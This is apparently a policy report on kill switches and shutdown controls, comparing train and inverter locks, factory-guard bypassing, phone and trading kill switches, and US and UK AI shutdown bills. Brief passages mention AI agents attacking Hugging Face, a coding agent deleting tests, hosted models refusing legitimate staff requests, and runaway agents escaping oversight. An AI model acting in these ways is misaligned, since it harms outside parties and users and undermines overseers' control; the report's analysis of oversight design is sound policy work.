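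SPS hired three members of the hacker group Dragon Sector, who got the trains running after two months of analysis, according to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*. They found software that locked a train under particular conditions. Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that one condition was standing still for 21 days. Others depended on the train's location, and the locations matched the yards of independent workshops.

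In December 2023, Newag (2023) denied installing faulty software and suggested that a competitor might have interfered with it. Newag (2025) adds that maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business, so it has no interest in causing breakdowns that would damage its reputation. That is a reasonable point about motive, but it does not explain the locations. Newag also sued SPS and the hackers for almost 6 million zlotys (about €1.4 million) over copyright, and its complaint weakened the interference theory by stating that the hackers had installed no modified software.

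Polish officials have taken the hackers' findings seriously but have not said who was responsible for the locks. Olszewski (2025), of the digital ministry, told parliament that the national cybersecurity team judged the hackers' reports credible. Bilewicz (2024), then acting national prosecutor, wrote that prosecutors in Kraków were investigating whether someone had deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains. A year later the investigation was still open, and Myrcha (2025), of the justice ministry, described finding whoever added the locks as one of its most important aims.

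The rail regulator had found no danger to passengers, according to Grabiec (2024) of the prime minister's office. All the stoppages that it knew of had happened during maintenance, when the trains were out of service. A lock that prevents a machine from starting usually does less harm than one that stops it halfway through a job. An AI agent in a hospital should therefore check its permission before it begins a task, and a lapsed permission should not interrupt it while it is ordering a drug.

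The lock on one Newag train was also faulty. Woźniak reports that train 31WE-015 locks every year from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021. Whoever wrote the lock seems to have intended it only for that visit, but the train was still locked for about three weeks every year. The hackers left the lock in place because changing the train's software to remove it would have required a new safety certificate.

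Hospitals could face the same problem if regulators approve a medical AI system together with its lock. An operator that finds a fault in the lock may have to choose between leaving it in place and fixing it, which would mean running an unapproved system.

Suppliers can also disable power equipment remotely. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had switched off solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. Inverters turn the current from solar panels into the kind that homes and the grid use. The shutdown led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye, and Reuters could not establish how many inverters had stopped.

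### Lost connections

In February 2020, a driver parked a car-share vehicle in a rural part of California with no phone coverage. Nothing in the car had broken, but it would not start again because it could not contact the company's network. Resolving the problem took hours and a tow truck, according to Ars Technica. The lock failed closed, and nobody had planned for a customer driving out of range.

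In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating under automatic control while technicians restored the links over the following weeks. If the turbines had needed regular permission to run, as a licensed AI chip would, and had received it by satellite, the attack could have shut them all down.

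This example should worry armies in particular. A lock passes the break-even test more easily if false triggers come at random, but connections tend to fail in wars and storms, when people most need the machines.

### An attacker at the switch

In 2010 more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop. The dealer had fitted the cars with a device that let it disable them remotely when owners fell behind on payments. According to *Wired*, police arrested a former employee who they said had used a colleague's account to get into the system. The trouble ended when the dealer changed its staff's passwords.

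An emergency brake has to be easy to reach, so an attacker can misuse it without a password. In February 2026 a man pulled the emergency brakes on a train taking oil to Ukraine through Poland. Psychiatrists concluded that he was insane at the time, so he will not stand trial, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Mołdawianin, który zatrzymał pociąg z ropą dla Ukrainy, nie stanie przed sądem* (2026). Poland's security agency is still investigating whether someone gave him the idea.

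Operators can sometimes find a dangerous shutdown mechanism before anyone misuses it. In 2025 Ruter, which says it runs half of Norway's public transport (Fortune, 2025), took two electric buses into a mountain to test them in isolation. One was a three-year-old Dutch VDL, and the other was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. Only the Yutong can receive software updates over the air. Ruter reports in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that the manufacturer could reach the Yutong's battery and power controls over the mobile network, and so could in theory stop the bus. According to ScandAsia, the manufacturer has this access legitimately, for maintenance.

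Yutong called remote control technically impossible. It says it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that these do not affect the vehicle's controls, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Ruter's finding is a better guide for an operator than Yutong's approval rule, because Ruter tested what the connection would allow, and an attacker would ignore the rule. Experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

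Ruter could keep its Yutong buses. Their critical systems have only one route to the outside world, so Ruter can easily cut a bus off from it. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and inspect each update before it reaches the bus. It wants these protections in place soon because it expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure.

A bus operator can cut a bus's connection and keep the bus running. An army with an isolated copy of a model can do much the same by testing each new version before using it. A hospital that uses a hosted model does not have this option, because the model stops working when the connection is cut.

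### What people do with locks that get in their way

A lock achieves nothing if people disable it. The best evidence on how often they do this comes from German factories, where safety guards stop a machine or keep workers away from its moving parts.

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) draws on 940 questionnaires about metalworking firms, roughly two-thirds of them from inspectors and safety specialists. Respondents estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of guards, permanently or for particular tasks. 43% of the reasons they gave were about time, such as working faster or meeting a target.

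Inspectors also filled in 202 detailed forms about bypassed guards that they found or that workers reported. More than half of these machines (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main problem. The forms don't measure how common bypassing is, because they covered only machines with bypassed guards.

Stefan Otto, of the German accident insurers' research institute, repeated the exercise across a wider range of industries between 2020 and 2022. The 839 participants estimated that 27.2% of machines had bypassed safeguards, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that most of them thought the problem had become less common over the past decade.

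The drop from 37% to 27% does not show that they were right, because the earlier survey counted guards in metalworking and the later one counted machines in many industries. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the earlier survey, the later figure was 39.6%. Both surveys relied on estimates, and the later one recruited volunteers through trade fairs, journals and social media. The exact percentages are uncertain, but bypassing is clearly common.

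Workers most often bypass safeguards during non-routine work. In the later survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as one of the main occasions, and about half named setting up or repairing a machine. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) explains that many machines offer no safe way to do these jobs. Hofmann (2022) writes in *Playing Dangerously with Fire* that workers experience a guard that makes their work harder or impossible as "a harassment". Light barriers and similar devices get in the way less, and 15% of respondents thought workers often or permanently bypassed them, compared with 45% for movable guards.

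Workers who bypass a machine's safety devices risk their own hands. Most people who work at an altered machine know it has been altered, but few sense any extra danger, according to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), although experts blame bypassing for about a quarter of machine accidents. A lock on an AI system mainly protects strangers, so the system's users have even less reason to tolerate it. The remedy for machines was a safe way to do awkward jobs. The equivalent for AI would be an approved setting for people whose work looks suspicious, such as the Hugging Face staff whose requests hosted models refused in July 2026.

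About half of respondents said a superior had known about bypassing at a company they worked for or supervised. Where managers tolerated bypassing, people had bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere, and 37% of respondents reported that it had caused an accident, compared with 18%. This is only a correlation, and firms with careless managers probably take other risks too. But it suggests that a hospital's board should treat a bypassed AI lock as its own failure and not just blame a doctor in a hurry.

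If operators chosen at random disabled the lock on a quarter of systems, the harm it prevents would fall from $80 million to $60 million, and the losses from false triggers would also fall by a quarter, so the break-even rate would stay the same. The result is worse if the operators who take the most risks are the ones who disable the lock, because it then mostly stops systems that were safe anyway. A regulator that does not know about the bypassing may also rely on protection that no longer exists.

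### Designs that make a false trigger cheaper

An operator can make a lock worth having by reducing the number of false triggers or the loss from each one. Four common designs mainly reduce the loss, and each works better against some causes of false triggers than others.

| Design | Fault in the lock | Lost connection | Attacker | Self-interested lock-holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated steps | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss if the system drops to a limited mode | Little help | Little help |
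| Earlier model | Helps if the fault affects only the new one | Helps if it runs locally | Helps if the switch cannot reach it | Helps if it runs locally or comes from another supplier |
| Local override with a record | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Regular drills | Reveal some faults early | Show what stops and for how long | Give staff practice at recovering | Give staff practice at switching supplier |

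If a lock restricts an agent in graduated steps, like those H.R. 9917 mentions, a hospital whose agent loses the power to order drugs can still use it to summarise notes. But an attacker or a hostile supplier would go straight to a full shutdown. A lock-holder could make that harder by requiring a second person's approval only for a full shutdown, which would keep the milder steps quick.

An earlier model is often good enough for routine work. NEPIC recommends considering one from the start, because the newest and most powerful models are the most likely to be shut down. The June 2026 suspension fits this advice, since Anthropic's older models stayed available. However, if the company closes the customer's account, the customer can lose access to both old and new models. NEPIC warns that hosting the model in the operator's own country does not solve this, because the company can still connect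 to the data centre and shut down the service.

A local override covers all four causes because someone on site can restart the system regardless of why it stopped. But that person can also overrule a justified stop. Suppose that, in the invented example, an override cuts the chance that the lock stops a disaster from 80% to 60%, and cuts the hospitals' loss from a false trigger from $500 million to $50 million. The lock then prevents $60 million of harm a year instead of $80 million, and the hospitals can accept 1.2 false triggers a year instead of 0.16. If the army's loss also fell by nine-tenths, to $2 billion, it could accept one false trigger every 33 years.

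The override should need a physical action by a person, so that a runaway agent can't use it. It should also expire after a few hours unless someone renews it. The record of its use should go automatically to someone outside the operator's organization, because the German survey suggests that managers often know about a bypass and let it continue. An override only works if the operator has something to restart, so hospitals that depend on a hosted model would need a local copy or a second supplier.

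Drills show whether the other designs work. NEPIC describes an accountancy firm that uses an AI agent to take on new clients. Losing the agent might be tolerable for a few days but disastrous after several weeks, so the firm would learn very little from a one-hour drill. A hospital could begin by cutting the connection on a quiet afternoon and later try a busy weekend. It should measure how long staff take to switch to the backup and how much work they lose. Each drill is itself a planned stop, so it also disrupts work.

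### The data that would settle the matter

An operator can estimate the loss from a false trigger through drills, but the number of false triggers has to come from experience. Lock-holders and operators would need to publish a record of every stop and every refusal, with:

- the cause, and whether the stop was justified;
- how long the system was down, and what people needed it for at the time;
- what the stop cost, and who bore the loss;
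- whether staff used an override or a bypass;
- how long the lock had been in service, including all the time when nothing went wrong.

The last item is easy to forget, but without it nobody can turn a list of failures into a yearly rate. Someone independent should also decide which stops were justified, because the government and Anthropic still disagree about the June 2026 suspension and would count it differently.

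The hospitals in the example would need about 19 years of service without a false trigger to show with 95% confidence that false triggers happen less than 0.16 times a year. Nineteen separate locks could provide that in a single year. The army would need about 750 years of service without a false trigger to show a rate below 0.004 a year.

These figures assume that the locks fail independently. Separate devices may well do so when the cause is a worn part. But if one official can stop every copy of a model at once, running 750 copies for a year provides only one year of evidence about that official's judgement.

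## Who pays for a shutdown control, and who gains?

A false trigger hurts the hospital using the system, and it also hurts the developer, which earns nothing from a hosted model while it is off. The developer also has to build and maintain the controls, which Bhargava told TechTarget is "costly and burdensome". The cost depends on how precise the controls have to be. In June, Anthropic could quickly cut off everyone from two models, but it could not quickly cut off only foreigners.

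Some customers will avoid a product that can be shut down. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, has raised concerns about business continuity. A hospital might move half its work to a second supplier, and the developer would lose that revenue even if nobody used the switch. The bill would not cover the second supplier if it were in its first year of sales.

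The costs and the benefits of a switch therefore go to different people.

| Party | What it pays | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lost sales, engineering, wary customers | Fewer disasters of its own making |
| Operator | Lost work, the price of a backup | Protection if the system harms it |
| Outsiders, such as Hugging Face | Very little | Protection from other people's systems |
| Rivals outside the law | Nothing | Customers who leave the developer |

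### What a developer gets in return

A developer might accept a shutdown switch to limit its legal liability. H.R. 9917 gives companies that comply no immunity from lawsuits, so any reduction in liability would have to come from the courts. A company that stopped a runaway agent within minutes could argue that it had taken reasonable care. But a company that had a working switch and didn't use it would be in a worse position than one that had none. Bhargava adds that some states will not let a company blame the AI for what happened.

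The bill offers companies one smaller benefit by exempting the non-public information they submit from freedom-of-information laws. A developer could report an embarrassing incident without revealing the details to competitors.

Demand from buyers also gives developers a reason to build a shutdown control. Bhargava says large companies do not always know when a supplier has turned on AI features in its software, and they can no longer simply unplug a machine in their own building. But these buyers mostly want a switch they can use themselves, so a developer can satisfy them without giving the government any power.

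The best commercial reason to accept a legal duty is that it binds competitors too. A developer that offers a government switch on its own may lose cautious customers to rivals. If every large developer must have one, those customers have fewer alternatives. This may partly explain why the industry's leaders were calling for regulation in September 2026 while Congress and President Trump held back, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports.

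### Fines compared with revenue

A company that defied an emergency order under H.R. 9917 could be fined up to $20 million a day, which would matter less to one that earns more.

| Yearly revenue from the technology | Revenue per day | Maximum fine, in days of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the bill's threshold) | $1.4 million | 14.6 |
| $2 billion | $5.5 million | 3.7 |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 1 |
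| $20 billion | $55 million | 0.4 |

The fine would ruin the smallest companies the bill covers, but the largest, which probably run the most capable models, could afford it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, so OpenAI already belonged in the bottom row.

A company that obeys a shutdown order loses less than its revenue, because a model that is off needs no computing power. Suppose computing costs half of revenue and the company can stop paying for it. A fine of $20 million a day then exceeds the daily loss for any company with annual revenue below $14.6 billion. But $20 million is the maximum, and the Secretary of Homeland Security must first offer a hearing. If the company expects an equal chance of paying the full fine or nothing, the threshold falls back to $7.3 billion.

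Customers who leave permanently could cost an operator more than either figure. If a week-long stop reduced sales by 5% over the following year, a company with $20 billion in annual sales would lose $1 billion in sales. The maximum fine for defying the order that week would be $140 million.

The U.S. House of Representatives' text also lets the Secretary refer a case to the Attorney General, even when a violation is only "about to occur". A federal court could then order the company to comply, and judges can keep raising the penalty for contempt until it does. For the largest developers, this is a more serious deterrent than the fine. The bill has no criminal penalties of its own, but Lutnick's letter in June threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties under export law.

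The smaller fine, up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain a shutdown capability, may work better. A company would weigh it against the cost of maintaining a switch. The fine could reach $730 million a year, and few switches can cost that much. H.R. 9917 would therefore give the biggest developers a stronger reason to build a switch than to use it when ordered. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid this. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue would come to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, equal to 30 days of the larger American fine.

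### Smartphones

Mobile phone companies had a similar argument over money and kill switches in 2013. Almost one in three American robberies involved a phone, and prosecutors in San Francisco and New York wanted every phone to have a switch that would disable it if stolen. Samsung proposed installing LoJack anti-theft software as standard. *Carriers reject kill switch for stolen smartphones* (Collins, 2013) reports that San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, said five big carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, had rejected the proposal.

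Gascón's evidence was a set of emails between a Samsung executive and a software developer. According to one, the carriers had ordered Samsung to remove the software as a standard feature from phones that were ready to ship. Gascón accused the carriers of protecting the billions of dollars they collected in theft insurance. Their trade association, CTIA, said that a hacker might trigger the switch and disable phones belonging to the police or the Defense Department. Nvidia made much the same objection to chip locks twelve years later.

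The emails suggest that the carriers refused, but they don't show why. Samsung's customers could still get LoJack by paying for a subscription, so the carriers apparently accepted the switch on some phones. This only partly weakens CTIA's explanation, because a standard feature would have given a hacker millions more targets. Collins also quotes a security executive, Ojas Rege, who doubted that profit motivated the resistance. But Rege's reason was that manufacturers care most about new features, while Gascón was accusing the carriers.

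The resistance did not last long. Apple added its Activation Lock to iPhones in September 2013, and CTIA announced a voluntary commitment the following April. Senator Brad Hoylman, who was sponsoring a New York bill on the subject, welcomed the commitment (Hoylman, 2014, *Statement by Senator Brad Hoylman on Smartphone “Kill Switch” Agreement*). In August, California went further with a law requiring new phones to have anti-theft features turned on by default from July 2015 (Kopytoff, 2014, *Smartphone thieves, meet California’s kill switch*). Retailers that knowingly broke the law faced penalties of $500 to $2,500, according to FindLaw. The major manufacturers decided to follow California's rule nationwide.

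Thefts of phones with the lock fell. Fortune (2014) gives early figures that New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, promoted, and Williams's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* covers a full year.

| Place and period | iPhones | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first five months of 2014 | Robberies down 19% | All robberies down 10%; Samsung thefts up 40% |
| San Francisco, six months from September 2013 | Robberies down 38% | Samsung robberies up 12% |
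| San Francisco, 2013 to 2014 | Thefts and robberies down 40% | All thefts and robberies down 22% |

The estimated size of the effect depends on the comparison. If New York's iPhone robberies had followed the trend for all robberies, they would have fallen by 10%, so the lock seems to have prevented about a tenth of them. If they had followed the trend for Samsung thefts, they would have risen by 40%, so the lock seems to have prevented about 42%. The second estimate is probably too high, because some thieves may have switched to stealing Samsung phones. In that case, the lock protected Apple's customers partly by shifting thefts to Samsung's customers.

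The figures also came from prosecutors who were campaigning for the switch, and crime was falling anyway. In San Francisco, thefts and robberies of all smartphones fell 27% in 2014, only slightly more than thefts and robberies in general. Property crime there fell by another 9% between 2015 and 2016, according to an article on MacSurfer, so later drops in phone theft may also partly reflect the general fall in crime.

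Apple's Activation Lock did not permanently deter thieves. In *Oral evidence* (2025) to the British Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, police said that reported phone thefts in London rose from 64,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024. About 80% of the stolen phones were Apple's, although Apple said that 91% of its British users had Activation Lock on. Police believe that criminals send about three-quarters of the phones abroad to be sold whole or broken up for parts.

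The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports that thefts and robberies fell by 12% in 2025 and by about another fifth in the first eight months of 2026. The force gives some of the credit to better security that Apple introduced in 2026, but that cannot explain the fall in 2025. The police had also been making many more arrests.

### A second switch for stolen phones

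Since October 2023 the London police have asked Apple and Google to block stolen phones from their cloud services anywhere in the world, using each phone's serial number. By June 2025 neither company had agreed. Kit Malthouse, a member of the committee, suggested that Apple was delaying because victims spend £50 million a year replacing phones stolen in London.

Replacement sales alone are a weak explanation. Apple's yearly sales exceed $400 billion, so even if every victim in London bought a new iPhone, those purchases would make up less than 0.02% of the total. Malthouse said that Apple also earns money from stolen phones in use abroad, but nobody gave the committee a figure for that. Apple's representative, Gary Davis, denied that the company benefits from theft. He said that more than 1,000 people a month impersonate Apple's users, and that some might have an innocent person's phone blocked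 to blackmail its owner.

British networks already block stolen phones by serial number, and police told the committee that Vodafone sees no significant abuse of the process, which is some evidence against Apple's worry. An operator can also reverse a mistaken block. The delay may have a simpler explanation than greed or worries about fraud, neither of which fully explains it. The companies would do the work and take the blame for mistakes, while other people would get most of the benefit.

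### Automated trading

Stockbrokers needed much less persuading, because a runaway trading program loses the broker's own money. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, made a mistake while installing new code in the system that sent its orders to the market. When trading opened on 1 August, the mistake set off an old, defective function. The US markets regulator (SEC, 2013) found that the system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

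Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, as much as it had lost in 70 seconds. The penalty added very little to the company's existing reasons for wanting a switch, yet those reasons had not been enough. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, and nobody acted on them.

A legal duty had not been enough either. Since 2010, a US rule has required brokers to control the risks of their market access in order to protect their own finances, other traders and the market as a whole (Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* summarises the rule's purpose). The SEC found that Knight's controls could not stop orders that exceeded the company's own limits. Knight was the first company the SEC punished under the rule.

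What happened next is unusual in the history of shutdown controls, because the industry asked for an external one. Eight weeks after Knight's loss, a group of exchanges, brokers and investors wrote to the regulator with proposals (Industry Working Group's *SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012)). Under their plan, which Gulf News describes, each broker would have a daily limit on its exposure at each exchange:

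1. When a broker reaches the limit, it receives an alert and reviews its trading.
2. If the activity is justified, the broker may raise its limit.
3. If the broker keeps breaching the limit, the exchange shuts off its trading.
4. The exchange restores access once the broker confirms by phone that it is ready.

The proposal dealt with many of the usual objections to an outside switch. The trigger was a number, which left the exchange little room for bad judgement. The broker could explain itself first, and a phone call would resolve a false trigger. H.R. 9917 has no measurable threshold for a loss-of-control scenario and no quick way for a developer to restart its model.

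European law makes the trading firm responsible for the shutdown control. *Kill functionality*, an article in the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, at every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which program, trader or client sent each order, so it can stop one of them without stopping the others. According to ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, a firm doesn't have to connect all its systems to a single button.

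American futures brokers also seem comfortable with such controls. All those that responded to an industry survey had some way to stop orders, according to Markets Media. Citadel, a large trading company, argued that exchanges were best placed to monitor everyone. It may well be right, but leaving the monitoring to exchanges would also give them much of the work.

### Locks that protect the owner's own money

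Phone companies also readily accept switches when their own money is at risk. Dion Price runs Trustonic, which can lock phones remotely for more than 70 carriers, retailers and lenders in 35 countries. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a shop that hands over a $1,000 phone for a $100 deposit needs some way to secure the other $900. His company can lock a phone within 30 seconds. Price was promoting his own product, but he has real customers, and many are in the industry whose American members once called a standard kill switch too dangerous.

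The obvious reason is that these companies keep the benefit. A lender that locks a phone over missed payments recovers its money, while a carrier that locks a stolen phone mostly helps the next would-be victim. Companies that protect their own money also tend to control the lock, so they can tolerate a false trigger or quickly undo it. The trading proposal shows that they will sometimes let an outsider hold the lock, provided the rules are clear and the lock mostly prevents their own losses.

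AI developers are in the brokers' position for some risks and the carriers' position for others. A developer whose agent runs up a huge computing bill, or leaks the company's own weights, will want to stop it at once. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. Making developers pay for what they break, as Senator Josh Hawley has suggested, would put them in a position more like Knight's. The trading case suggests that such a law would make developers want a switch more, but would not ensure that they built a good one.

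### California's two attempts

California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill, would have set shutdown requirements for developers of very expensive models. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of every copy under its control. It would also have had to describe the conditions under which it would do so. The developer would have decided when to shut down, and no official could have ordered a shutdown in an emergency. But for a first serious violation, state lawyers could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

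OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow progress and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should make the rules instead. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were, and pointed out that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, warned that the bill would discourage open release.

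Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, attacked the shutdown duty most directly. She argued in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer might later have to delete it. Wiener had already limited the duty to copies the developer controlled, so Li's fear was largely misplaced for downloaded models. Li also had a commercial interest, because Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her start-up, but that doesn't affect whether her argument was right.

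The industry was divided. Anthropic first asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported it. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading developers signed a letter in favour, although many of them presumably owned shares that the bill might have made less valuable.

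Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it could miss a smaller model in a dangerous role. This objection has some merit, and it doesn't concern any company's profits.

A year later he signed S.B. 53, also by Wiener, which has no shutdown duty. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, though some technology trade groups criticised it. S.B. 53 also left out the independent audits and some of the legal liability in the earlier bill, and in 2024 companies may have cared more about those than about the shutdown duty.

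### Positions on the 2026 bills

Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists only advocacy groups as supporters of H.R. 9917 on its website, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Bhargava expects companies to object to the cost, but she hesitates to predict "significant" opposition to the bill because members of both parties want a narrow solution.

Developers' broader statements partly show where they stand. In June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process. That power had just cost the company money, but the conditions Anthropic attached to it would have helped the company. OpenAI told California in 2024 to leave the matter to Congress, but its 2026 requests to Congress do not include a power for anyone outside the company to stop a model.

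The Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both parties introduced on 15 September, would probably be easier for developers to accept. McEachran reports that it would have a federal standards agency write standards and best practices for controlling AI agents. Developers would get the same guidance as their competitors and would still decide whether to shut down their systems.

### Telling self-interest from principle

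Several objections to an external switch would hold even if no money were at stake, so a university or charity running its own model would share them. A hacker could take over the switch, a mistaken order could leave a hospital without its system, and no developer can recall weights that others have downloaded. The claims that a rule will cut sales, help rivals or drive companies away depend on money, though they may still be true.

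Most companies make both kinds of objection at once, so it is hard to tell from their public statements which one motivates them. Lawmakers could learn more by removing the commercial reasons, with a bill that binds every competitor and compensates developers for stops that a court later finds unjustified. A developer that then dropped its opposition was probably worried about money, while one that still opposed the bill because of hackers would be more credible, especially if it could name a design it would accept.

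Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold in H.R. 9917 is another way to test whether warnings about hackers reflect a real risk. The two groups sell similar products and face similar hackers, so if only those above the threshold gave warnings, the warnings would look like an excuse. The risk would more likely be real if both groups gave them, or if nonprofit laboratories did too.

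Internal documents would be the best evidence, and the Samsung emails nearly provided it. An engineer's assessment of the hacking risk, written before any bill existed, would be much stronger evidence than a letter to a senator. Developers already routinely cut off customers who break their rules, so Congress could also ask each developer how it protects the switch it uses to do this. If that switch is secure enough to protect the developer's business, the developer needs to explain why a similar one could not protect the public.

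## Would the switch stop the system?

Some people oppose shutdown controls because they expect a switch to cost law-abiding companies a great deal and stop very little. A dangerous agent might be running abroad or on a machine nobody knows about. The British government made a similar objection in September 2026, when it rejected a proposal to let a minister shut down data centres.

### A power over data centres

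Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The campaign group ControlAI worked with him on it, as its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes. Eleven other MPs, two of them Conservatives, sponsored the amendment.

*Alex Sobel's amendment* in the UK Parliament would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. Ministers would not have to write those regulations, so passing the amendment would not by itself create a switch.

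The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks would include large-scale disruption to essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. It would not matter whether the AI had acted by itself or on a hacker's instructions. This is a much higher bar than the one in the American bill, H.R. 9917, which could cover a coding agent that deletes some tests.

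Data centres that train or run AI would have to prepare for an order in advance. The regulations would require them to:

- install the equipment they need to carry it out;
- provide a secure channel for the Secretary of State to use;
- hold regular emergency exercises;
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent another one before they reopen.

Failing to comply would be a criminal offence. If the Secretary of State reasonably believed that an operator was committing that offence or might be about to, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves, without waiting for a fine to make the operator comply.

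The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order, whereas H.R. 9917 sets no deadline for telling Congress. The High Court could cancel the officials' requirements and award compensation, but the amendment gives a right to go to the court only when officials step in over a suspected offence. An operator that immediately obeyed a mistaken order, or a hospital whose records were in the building, would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

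The amendment also has a gap that could defeat its purpose, because it covers only AI systems available to "a substantial number of individuals" in the UK or to essential services. Read literally, this excludes an agent that a criminal runs privately in a British data centre, and one that has escaped and serves nobody. The drafters clearly had runaway systems in mind, because they also wanted reports every six months on AI that could "escape human oversight".

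Small data centres are another gap. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told a committee in February that the Bill defines data centres by their capacity, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Smaller ones come partly under the Bill if they supply essential services. An agent that needs only a few chips could run in a small data centre that doesn't supply them.

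### Why the government said no

When the House of Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). That is true, but people in Britain also use models that run elsewhere.

In the same debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, reminded ministers that the US government had just withdrawn foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5. It had done so with a single letter to the American developer, which cut off every user in Britain. A British minister could not have cut off American users, even by closing every data centre in Britain, because the developer and its other servers were outside British jurisdiction.

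Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thought the decision understandable. He considers a single country's switch unworkable unless the AI providers and the whole infrastructure take part (Monitor, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, 2026, a Slovenian report). If Britain closed its own data centres, the same models would still be available from servers in Ireland or Virginia.

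A few days earlier, Clement-Jones, one of the proposers, had called the powers a "vital safety net" that would halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. On this view, the switch only has to stop one system from doing damage in Britain, even if the model still exists elsewhere.

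Suppose an AI system in a London data centre helps run the electricity grid and starts disconnecting power stations. Shutting it down would end the danger, even if copies of the same model kept running in Virginia, because those copies have no access to the British grid. But if a gang abroad were using the Virginia copies to attack the grid, closing the London data centre would not stop the attack, and it would take away a system that the grid's engineers might need.

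The government's objection is therefore strong when the threat is an attack from outside the country, but weak when it is a failure inside the country. Even then, the grid company could normally turn off its own system. A minister's switch would help only if the company refused, failed to notice the problem or had lost control.

Since September the government has looked for ways to learn about dangerous systems rather than shut them down. It tabled its own amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham,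 called for an international agreement that would, among other aims, let people tell when AI is going wrong "and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

These measures would help officials work out which company to contact, but they would be less useful if that company had no business in Britain and did not respond.

### Three incidents compared

Suppose a British hospital discovers an intruder in its network, and an AI system is carrying out most of the attack. The hospital can disconnect its own machines, but to stop the attacker, investigators have to find where the AI is running.

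| | Criminal using a hosted model | Agent on rented servers in several countries | Open-weight model on the criminal's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom investigators must find | The developer, then the account | Every company renting it a server | The criminal and the machine |
| What they could then stop | One account, or the model for everyone | The servers at each company | That machine |
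| What would remain | Other suppliers' models and any stolen passwords | Copies on servers nobody has found | Backups and everyone else's downloads |

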